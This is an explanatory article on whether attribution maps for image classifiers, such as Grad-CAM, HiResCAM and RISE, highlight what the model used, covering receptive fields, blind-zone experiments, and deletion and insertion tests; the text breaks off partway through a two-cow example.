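# Do attribution maps for image classifiers pick out recognisable objects? Deletion and insertion tests as a check

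## What an attribution map claims, and the two questions to ask of it

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cow", "sheep" or "tractor". An attribution map assigns each pixel or patch of that photograph a score for its contribution to the classifier's answer. People usually view the map as a heat map, tinted red where the scores are high, and papers also call it a saliency map. Researchers have made such maps since the early 2010s, mostly to find out whether a classifier reaches its answers for good reasons.

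The red areas are often large and vague. They may cover half a cow and some of the field behind it, so the viewer has to guess what the classifier responded to.

### From pixels to class scores

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which are built from a stack of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, often three pixels wide, and slides each one across its input. At every position, the filter multiplies the numbers under it by its weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the local pattern matches the filter. The grid of results from one filter is called a feature map. Filters in the first layer respond to edges and colours. Later layers take in feature maps instead of pixels, so their filters can respond to combinations such as fur or an ear. Feature maps also get smaller in later layers, so one cell of a late map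 stands for a sizeable area of the photograph.

From the last feature maps the network computes one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. If cow, sheep and horse are the only classes and have logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probability of cow is about 87%. If the sheep logit rises to 5, the probability of cow falls to just under 50%, although the cow logit is still 5. So if covering part of a photograph lowers the probability of cow, it may have reduced the evidence for a cow or introduced evidence for something else.

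Training adjusts the filter weights until the network gives the right labels on a large set of photographs. The network can use any pattern that helps with this, whether or not a person would count it as part of the object. A vision transformer, the main alternative design, cuts the image into square patches and passes information between all of them in every layer. It often collects the result in an extra "class token", from which it computes the logits.

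### How researchers compute the maps

The map that takes the least compute uses the derivative of the logit for "cow" with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The size of the derivative is the pixel's score. A derivative only measures the effect of tiny changes, so if a little more or less fur makes no difference to the output, the fur scores near zero, even when removing all of it would change the answer. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) discusses this problem as gradient saturation.

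Integrated Gradients gets round it by starting from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, fading in the real image $x$, and adding up the gradients along the way. Pixel $i$ receives

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the model's output for the class and $\alpha$ runs from the reference to the photograph. The scores then add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs on the two images. The price is the dependence on the reference. With a black one, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel, so the black patches of a Friesian cow score nothing however much the model depends on them.

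Class activation maps start from feature maps instead of pixels. The method weights each feature map of a late layer by how much it counts towards the chosen class, adds the weighted maps together, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM, the best-known of these methods, calculates the weights from gradients.

Perturbation methods ignore the inside of the network. They change the image and record what happens to the output. Occlusion slides a blank square across the photograph and scores each position by the drop. LIME divides the image into superpixels (small patches of similar colour), switches off random selections of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, with the weights serving as scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did without the superpixels. They multiply the photograph by many random masks, each a coarse on-off grid enlarged into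 soft blotches, and run the classifier on every masked copy. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M)\mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

where $I$ is the image, $M$ a random mask, and $\odot$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In one of their examples, a standard network called ResNet50 had reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" fell on the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few black sheep in it. This is the sort of discovery people hope for from a map.

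Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, because each must define what it means for a pixel to be absent or choose a reference for comparison. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that there isn't even agreement on what the maps are for. A map therefore needs an external test, and the right test depends on the question being asked.

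### Used by the model, or recognisable to a person

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but their argument also applies to images. They treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered most to the model's decision, and that claim can be false. Faithfulness is their word for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, uses a strict definition of faithfulness in which an explanation should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region.

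Recognisability is narrower than plausibility. It concerns only whether a person looking at the highlighted region would see an object there. If the classifier answers "cow" and the map highlights a tractor, the region is recognisable even though a tractor is a poor reason for that answer.

A photograph shows a cow on grass, with a tractor at the edge of the field and a strip of empty sky. If we knew that a classifier answered "cow" based only on the cow's head and the texture of the grass, this one image would contain all four combinations: the head is recognisable and affects the answer, the grass texture affects the answer but isn't a recognisable object, the tractor is a recognisable object but doesn't affect the answer, and the empty sky isn't an object and doesn't affect the answer.

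| | A person sees an object there | A person sees no object there |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used the region** | the cow's head | a patch of grass |
| **The model did not use it** | the tractor | a patch of sky |

Most viewers would probably find a map with red on the head and the tractor tidier than the faithful map, which has red on the head and a smear of grass.

The grass in this example is realistic. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. On an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. A few photographs are weak evidence, so their main experiment used wildlife cameras at twenty fixed locations. A classifier got 19% of animal images wrong at the locations where it had trained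 and 41% wrong at new ones. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error rate at new locations was still more than twice as high, so the wider scenery can't be the whole explanation. Lighting and cameras also differed between sites. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network that made the opposite mistake, labelling an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

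Recent models still use the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut the objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, and filled the holes with artificial scenery. The top prediction of six representative models was still the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Putting the object alone on a neutral background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points. These classifiers therefore rely mainly on the object and partly on its surroundings, so a faithful attribution map should highlight some of the background.

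This makes it risky to grade maps by how well they match objects. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road helped produce the answer "car", a map that includes the road is correct, yet it scores lower when compared with a box a person drew around the car.

Asking people to judge faithfulness directly doesn't work either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

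Researchers who want to identify objects in a heat map often use a segmentation model, a separate program that divides an image into regions and outlines each one, such as the cow and the tractor. Some segmentation models also name the regions. In either case, the outlines come from the photograph and carry no information about the classifier, so a clean outline around the cow helps a person recognise it but adds no evidence that the classifier used it.

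### Necessary and sufficient evidence

"The model used this region" can mean that the region was sufficient for the label or that it was necessary. Kelly and Chockler (2025) define both terms in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier keeps its label when a masking value replaces all the other pixels. A set is necessary if masking only those pixels changes the label. In each case, they look for a minimal set, with no unneeded pixels. Insertion tests probe for sufficient evidence, and deletion tests probe for necessary evidence.

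A region can be sufficient for the label without being necessary. If a photograph shows two cows in a field, either cow may be sufficient and neither necessary, because covering one leaves the other in view. A region may also be necessary but not sufficient, as when the classifier gives the label only if both the head and the grass are visible.

Showing a classifier more of an image does not always increase its support for the correct label. Kelly and Chockler took a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and found a subset of its pixels that was sufficient for the same label. When they added back a few more pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. Restoring the rest of the photograph changed it back to "ladybug".

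Kelly and Chockler's washbasin example shows that a set of pixels can be sufficient for a label even when the classifier's confidence is low. ResNet50 labelled the whole photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was sufficient for the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set, both sufficient and necessary, reached about 0.76, higher than the whole photograph. With that set masked out, ResNet50 labelled the image "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler avoid claiming that their pixel sets are easier for people to interpret than other explanations, and there is no reason to expect a minimal set to look like a washbasin.

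### Why a sensible-looking map can mislead

The main practical use of attribution maps is to catch classifiers that depend on spurious cues, patterns that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and badly on those from elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Maps have exposed cues like this. In a well-known demonstration, LIME highlighted the snow in the background as the evidence for "wolf".

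Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how far this success extends. They trained models on images with a planted cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) and confirmed that adding the cue to other images shifted the models' predictions towards the associated class. Gradient-based maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the investigator already knew what to look for and had images containing the cue. The maps did much worse with the blur, and they also pointed to a cue in models that did not depend on it.

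The same researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been warned about possible spurious cues could not detect the problem, whichever explanation they saw. Attribution maps did not help those who had been warned either. Only a method that tests for concepts named in advance helped them, and only when the cues were visible. The maps in this part of the study came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, so the result may not hold for Grad-CAM.

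In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after pasting a red square into the corner of the training images that contained sheep. The network learned to associate the square with sheep, and often labelled sheep as cows in test photographs without it. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The cause was the missing square, which no map of that photograph could have highlighted, but a viewer would naturally conclude that the network had confused the animal's features with a cow's. Bacha and George found the cause by tracing the prediction back to the training images.

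Images can contain cues that people cannot see. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, note that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays in which the relevant signs are invisible to people. They object that most work with attribution maps examines one image at a time and assumes that the cue is visible. A perfectly faithful map of a model that predicts sex might highlight a region where a radiologist sees nothing of interest, and the radiologist might well dismiss it as noise.

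## Why Grad-CAM highlights broad areas

A Grad-CAM map of a cow in a field is usually a soft red blob over the cow and some of the grass. The blob should cover the grass if the grass helped to produce the answer, but much of the spread comes from the method. Grad-CAM computes its scores on a very coarse grid, and each cell depends on pixels far outside its own square. In some networks, an averaging step also puts red on places that had no effect on the answer.

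### From feature maps to heat map

The older method, class activation mapping (CAM), only works on networks that end with global average pooling and a single linear layer. The pooling reduces each of the last feature maps to its average, and the linear layer computes every logit as a weighted sum of those averages. The weights show how much each feature map counts towards a class, so CAM uses them directly. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the weights from gradients instead, so that the method also works on other convolutional networks without changes or retraining.

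Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $z_c$ for the logit of the chosen class. Grad-CAM runs the photograph through the network and computes the derivative of $z_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. If map $k$ responds to fur, the derivative measures how fast the cow logit would rise if the fur response at that position became slightly stronger. Grad-CAM then averages the derivatives over the $N$ cells of each map, which leaves one weight per map:

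$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose a network had only two feature maps, one for fur with a weight of 0.5 and one for wheels with a weight of −0.2. A cell on the cow has activations of 6 and 1, so its score is 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8. A cell on the tractor has activations of 0 and 5, so its score is −1, which ReLU changes to 0. A cell on the edge of the cow has activations of 2 and 2, so its score is 0.6. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because cells with negative scores probably belong to other classes. Without it, their maps sometimes spread beyond the chosen class and located it less accurately.

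To make a picture, the software divides every score by the largest one, so the three cells become 1, 0 and 0.21, and then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Because of the division, the top cell is always fully red, however weak the evidence for the class, and the apparent breadth of the map depends on the cut-off. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. The cell on the cow's edge, at 0.21, would pass that cut-off but not one of 50%.

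### A grid of 49 cells

A ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, so a photograph 224 pixels wide ends up as a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, and a Grad-CAM map can't outline anything smaller. A square road sign 40 pixels wide covers 3% of the photograph but overlaps between four and nine cells, depending on its position. If all of those cells respond, the map highlights between 8% and 18% of the photograph.

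Enlarging the map spreads the colour further. Bilinear interpolation, the usual technique, places each score at the centre of its cell and fills in the pixels between by blending the nearest four scores. A single cell with a score of 1 among zeros becomes a patch that fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. The patch is 64 pixels across, covers four times the area of the cell, and has a rounded outline unrelated to the shape of any object.

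In VGG-16, an older network, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide. Earlier layers have finer grids. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 56 by 56 as a typical size for a shallow layer, but filters there respond to edges and textures that many classes share, and the maps are noisy. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and position. They found that Grad-CAM became much worse at separating classes as they moved to shallower layers.

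The Grad-CAM paper acknowledges that its map could locate a cat but was too coarse to show why the network had answered "tiger cat". It therefore introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the map by a pixel-level gradient map to bring out the stripes, ears and eyes. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives a good reason to distrust that detail. It cites an experiment in which Guided Grad-CAM still produced convincing pictures after researchers had randomised the network's parameters, although plain Grad-CAM passed the same check.

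### What each cell depends on

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the photograph that can affect its value. One filter three pixels wide has a receptive field of three pixels. A second filter of the same width on top of it has one of five, because each cell under it reaches a pixel further. The field grows faster when filters move in larger steps, or strides. For a simple chain of $L$ layers, with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width

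$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Late in a ResNet-50, where neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, one more filter three cells wide adds 2 × 32 = 64 pixels.

The table in the article's software library, *receptive field*, lists ResNet-50's receptive field as 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the photograph. The offsets in the table imply that even a corner cell's receptive field extends past the opposite edge of the photograph. So any pixel can, in principle, affect any of the 49 cells.

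In practice, some pixels in a cell's theoretical receptive field influence it much more than others. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases this influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, so only a fraction of the field has a real effect. A cell therefore depends mostly on the pixels beneath and around its square. A cell over the grass may respond strongly to the flank of the cow beside it, and Grad-CAM will then colour the grass red.

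### Averaging the gradients

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, so it can highlight irrelevant areas when later layers weight the same activation differently at different positions. For example, a feature map might have an activation of 4 in both a top cell and a bottom cell, followed by a linear layer with a weight of 1 for the top cell and 0 for the bottom. The logit is 1 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 4, and all of it comes from the top cell. The gradients equal the weights, 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 0.5 and gets (2, 2). The heatmap therefore highlights both cells equally, although changing the bottom cell's activation would not change the logit.

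HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin propose instead, leaves out the average and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example, HiResCAM gives (4, 0), the true contributions. It always gives the true contributions when the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single linear layer. The logit is then a constant plus a sum of weights times activations, and HiResCAM adds up those products in each cell before ReLU removes the negative totals. If several layers follow the last convolution, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to give the true contributions.

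Averaging can also make a map too small. If the weights in the example were 1 and −1, their average would be zero and Grad-CAM would highlight nothing, while HiResCAM would still assign 4 to the top cell.

Draelos and Carin tested how different the two kinds of map look to people. They modified a ResNet-34 to end in one linear layer without pooling, and drew 250 random pairs of photograph and label from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with twenty kinds of object. Online workers saw the two maps side by side, without knowing which was which, and said which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the labelled object. Five workers answered each question, giving 3,750 answers from 42 people.

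In 16 of the 20 classes, more answers named Grad-CAM's highlight as larger than named HiResCAM's. For dogs, 71% of answers chose Grad-CAM and 14% chose HiResCAM, with the rest seeing no difference. For potted plants, 22% chose Grad-CAM and 68% chose HiResCAM. In one potted plant photograph, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the scene that had contributed. The percentages for individual classes are uncertain because there were only about a dozen pictures per class on average, but Grad-CAM's highlight came out smoother in all 20 classes.

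In 18 classes, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be more focused on the object than HiResCAM's. But HiResCAM gives the exact contribution of each cell in this network and Grad-CAM does not, so anyone choosing between them by eye would usually have chosen the less faithful map. The region people recognise may not be the region the model used.

The error can matter in medicine. In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

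### A network with a blind zone

A stricter check is to build a network in which part of the photograph cannot affect the output. Any red there is then a mistake. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, did this first on paper. Their model has one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and one linear layer, all with random weights, except that the linear layer's weights for the bottom half of the grid are zero. They proved that with more than 20 filters the expected Grad-CAM score of any cell satisfies

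$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where $V$ is the number of filters, $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the grid sizes before and after pooling, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random weights, and $m$ is the patch of pixels under the cell. Only $m$ depends on the photograph, and its length $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is zero only for a black patch. So the expected score is positive wherever there is something to see, including the half that cannot affect the output.

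In a random network, the total before ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive. The expected score is above zero only because ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM can highlight the half of the image that an untrained network cannot see, but it doesn't show what happens after training.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues took a VGG-16, removed its final pooling layer, and fixed at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine of the fourteen rows of cells to the rest of the network. They traced the connections back to the photograph and found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. They then trained the network on ImageNet. Its top five answers included the correct label for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction. They think accuracy fell so little because objects in ImageNet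 photographs tend to be in the middle.

Each test image contains two animals of the same kind, one above the blind zone and one inside it. The 100 STACK-MIX images join the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. The join is obvious, so a second set of 100 images, STACK-GEN, comes from an image generator and shows one animal stacked on another.

The score in the table below is the size of the map inside the blind zone as a percentage of the size of the whole map. "Size" here means the square root of the sum of squared pixel scores, so the score isn't a share of the coloured area. A completely even map would score 49, and a correct one would score zero.

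| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | average of positive gradients, rescaled by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, with more weight on active cells | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | class score when the map masks the photograph | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in the class score when the map is zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
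| Opti-CAM | search for the weights that give the highest class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern of variation in the maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | a separate gradient for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method that uses one weight per feature map put red in the blind zone, whether or not it used gradients. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform map would have. The differences among Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are small compared with the variation from image to image. An animal in the blind zone strongly activates the feature maps there, so the error may well be smaller in ordinary photographs.

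HiResCAM scored zero because the gradients in the blocked cells are zero, but it had the opposite fault of leaving too much of the photograph blank. The five working rows of cells lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, and interpolation extends the colour down to row 88, leaving the bottom 61% of the photograph blank. Those cells have receptive fields that extend down to row 170, so only the bottom 24% could not affect the answer. More than a third of the photograph could therefore affect the answer but received no score, which shows that HiResCAM can be wrong about pixels even when it is exact about cells.

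### Networks where averaging makes no difference

None of this applies to an ordinary ResNet-50. It ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so apart from a constant the logit is

$$z_c = \sum_k w_k \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

and the derivative with respect to any cell of map $k$ is $w_k/N$. Averaging a set of identical numbers changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map at the last convolutional layer of such a network, once normalisation has removed the constant factor. They list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. The blind zone would not work there in the same form either, because the linear layer has no separate weights for the top and bottom of a feature map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNet-like networks to future work.

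Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, found this equality in practice. They converted malicious programs into images, trained a small network called MobileNetV2 to recognise the malware family, and compared the two kinds of map. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maps differed by 0.00000004 on average, about the size of rounding error. The algebra points to the pooling layer as the cause, because after global average pooling every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, whatever the size of the grid. The paper instead attributes the agreement to the small 7 by 7 grid.

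If the last-layer map of a ResNet-50 is too broad, switching to HiResCAM won't narrow it. The cause could still be the grid, the receptive fields, or the network's use of a broad area of the image.

### What the later methods change

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM methods. Most methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change either the weights or the layer that supplies the maps. Giving each position its own weight can deal with the averaging problem, but a finer grid requires taking the maps from a different layer.

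Grad-CAM++ still gives each feature map one weight and uses the same grid as Grad-CAM. It computes the weights from positive gradients and higher derivatives, mainly to do better on photographs with several objects of the same class. Its blind-zone score was higher than Grad-CAM's, as expected for a method that aims to cover more of the objects.

Score-CAM does not use gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, uses it as a mask that dims everything the map did not respond to, and runs the classifier on the result to get a class score, which becomes the map's weight. This avoids gradient saturation but is slow, because each feature map needs its own run and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them in its last convolutional layer. The weights may be better, but Score-CAM still applies a single weight to each whole map, and its grid is as coarse as Grad-CAM's.

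LayerCAM addresses both the averaging of gradients and the coarse grid. Like HiResCAM, it multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. At the last layer of the VGG network with the blind zone, it should leave the blocked cells empty because their gradients are zero, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not include it in their test. Its makers also apply it to earlier layers, which have finer grids. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) found in *Poly-CAM* that the resulting maps contain some of the noise in the gradients. Their own method does not use gradients. It starts with the coarse map from the last layer and repeatedly multiplies it by feature maps from earlier layers, rescaled so that each block of the image keeps roughly its original share of the score.

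RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a simpler version of the same idea. It takes any CAM method, computes a map at each of several layers from shallow to deep, enlarges them all to the size of the photograph, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$L_{\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L_{l'}$$

where $l$ is the shallowest layer in use. A pixel stays red only if it has a high score in every map. The shallow maps contribute the detail, and the deep maps suppress edges and textures that have little to do with the class.

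Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on five CAM methods and four networks, using their own score, which combines a pixel-removal test with two other measures, one of which rewards small highlights. The average score rose in 13 of the 20 combinations. For Grad-CAM++ on a ResNet-18 it rose from 0.37 to 0.51, but on Swin-Tiny, a transformer, it fell from 0.15 to 0.07. These figures compare refined maps with unrefined maps from the same shallow layer, which few people would use, so they don't establish that RefineCAM is more faithful than ordinary Grad-CAM at the last layer. Multiplying maps also cannot restore a region that one of them left out, and it doesn't change the receptive fields. A sharp edge in the refined map may follow an edge in the photograph that happened to lie inside the broad area highlighted in the deep-layer map. Eshghi and colleagues warn more generally that high-resolution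 maps may suit segmentation better, but that their connection to what causes the model's output is less clear.

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, criticise Grad-CAM's maps as incomplete because they pick out only the most distinctive parts of an object. Their method removes the weakest scores from a Grad-CAM map and blends the rest with a Score-CAM map to cover more of the object. A map can be too broad and still incomplete if it includes grass around a cow's head but misses the hindquarters. If the classifier used only the head, however, extending the map to the rest of the cow makes it more recognisable but less faithful. Researchers who use CAM maps to train segmentation models want the map to cover the whole cow, but Draelos and Carin point out that this is a different goal from explaining a classifier, even though the two literatures share methods and names.

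### When the evidence is broad

Even a perfect method would produce a broad map if the classifier used evidence from a broad area. Draelos and Carin give the examples of the tracks under a train and the water around a boat. Bersch and colleagues' classifiers lost a lot of accuracy without a natural background, so some of the red around the cow probably marks evidence the classifier used.

It is hard to say how much the networks rely on an object's surroundings. Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM's maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The average overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was about 29% for both of their networks. They take this low figure as a sign that the networks made some use of backgrounds and accompanying objects. That may be right, but the overlap would also be low if the map's grid were coarse or if the network relied on only part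 of the object, such as the head.

Evidence can also be spread across an object. Fur covers most of a cow, and a field may contain twenty cows. If the network adds up a little evidence from each patch of fur, the correct map is a large pale area with no obvious centre, and shrinking it to one spot makes it less accurate. Finer-CAM, one of the methods that Eshghi and colleagues review, instead explains why the score for one class is higher than that for a similar class. If the two classes are cow and horse, fur that supports both about equally should drop out of the map, even though it helped to raise the cow score.

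## How deletion and insertion tests work

A deletion test removes the parts of a photograph that an attribution map scores highest and measures how far the classifier's output falls. An insertion test shows the classifier those parts first and measures how quickly the output recovers. Neither test requires a person to outline the object, so the results are evidence about what the model used rather than whether a person would recognise it.

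### Origins

The idea started as pixel flipping, a test for images in which every pixel is either black or white. The tester flips the highest-scoring pixels one by one and watches the classifier's output. A colour pixel has no opposite, so in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced small regions with random noise.

They wanted a measure that didn't depend on what people expect to see. For example, a map that highlights the whole of a handwritten 3 looks right but doesn't show what separates it from an 8. Part of the evidence is the gap on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke, so a good map should highlight some blank paper. In their test on three large photo collections, the best maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method some of them had developed. It divides the classifier's output among the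 neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, defined the regions that an ideal map should find. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In their photograph of seals, the smallest sufficient region was a small patch showing part of one seal's face, with whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident that this was a seal, although Dabkowski and Gal thought even a person would find it hard to recognise. The smallest destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for every seal in the picture.

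Finding such regions requires searching through possible masks. Deletion and insertion tests avoid this search by using the map's own ranking of pixels. They measure how quickly the classifier's answer is destroyed or restored as pixels are removed or added in that order.

### The two algorithms

Most papers now use the definitions that Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2018 along with RISE, their method of random masks. The deletion test goes like this:

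1. Run the classifier on the photograph and record the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Set the highest-scoring pixels that remain, a fixed number at a time, to zero. Run the classifier again and record the new probability.
3. Repeat until the whole image is blank.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve (AUC).

With $n$ equal steps and recorded probabilities $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the area is

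$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

which is just the average height of the curve. A low value is good, because it means that the probability collapsed early.

The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. At each step it restores the original values of the highest-scoring pixels that are still blurred, until the photograph is complete. In this test, a high AUC is good.

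Suppose a photograph has four patches showing a cow's head, its flank, some grass and the sky, and the map ranks them in that order. The table gives the probability of "cow" as we delete the patches, first in the map's order and then in reverse.

| Patches removed | Head, flank, grass, sky | Sky, grass, flank, head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.60 |
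| Three | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All four | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the map's order, the average heights of the four steps are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, so the deletion AUC is 0.325. In the opposite order, they are 0.875, 0.725, 0.45 and 0.20, so the AUC is 0.5625. The map's order does better on this test because its AUC is lower.

An AUC of 0.325 means little on its own. Even if removing the head had brought the probability straight down to 0.10, the AUC would still have been 0.20. The score needs to be compared with the score for another ordering, so Sarpong and Commey describe a faithful map as one whose deletion curve falls quickly and whose insertion curve rises quickly relative to a random ordering.

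Both tests use only the order of the scores, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank*. If the head scores 0.9, the flank can score 0.89 or 0.1 without changing the AUC, as long as the order of the pixels stays the same. Two maps that rank the pixels identically get identical results, even if one colours the grass bright red and the other pale pink. The tests therefore can't be used to decide how much of the image should be red.

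### Why RISE deletes to black but inserts into blur

The two tests hide pixels in different ways. Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred copy of the photograph because pixels restored to a plain canvas create an outline of their own. If the first region to appear happens to be oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon with high confidence. On the blurred copy, the region's edges are much less sharp. Petsiuk and colleagues also noticed that this choice raised the insertion scores of every method they compared.

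Blurring pixels can remove too little information for a deletion test. A good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings and the remaining coarse colours, so the probability would hardly change. Replacing the pixels with a constant value removes more information but can add misleading evidence, such as the edges of a black patch. Other replacement images also have problems.

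### When one test misses the evidence

A hypothetical photograph shows two identical cows, one in each half. The classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 when both are visible, 0.93 when only one is, and 0.05 when neither is. Deleting the first cow lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, while inserting the same cow into an empty field raises it from 0.05 to 0.93.

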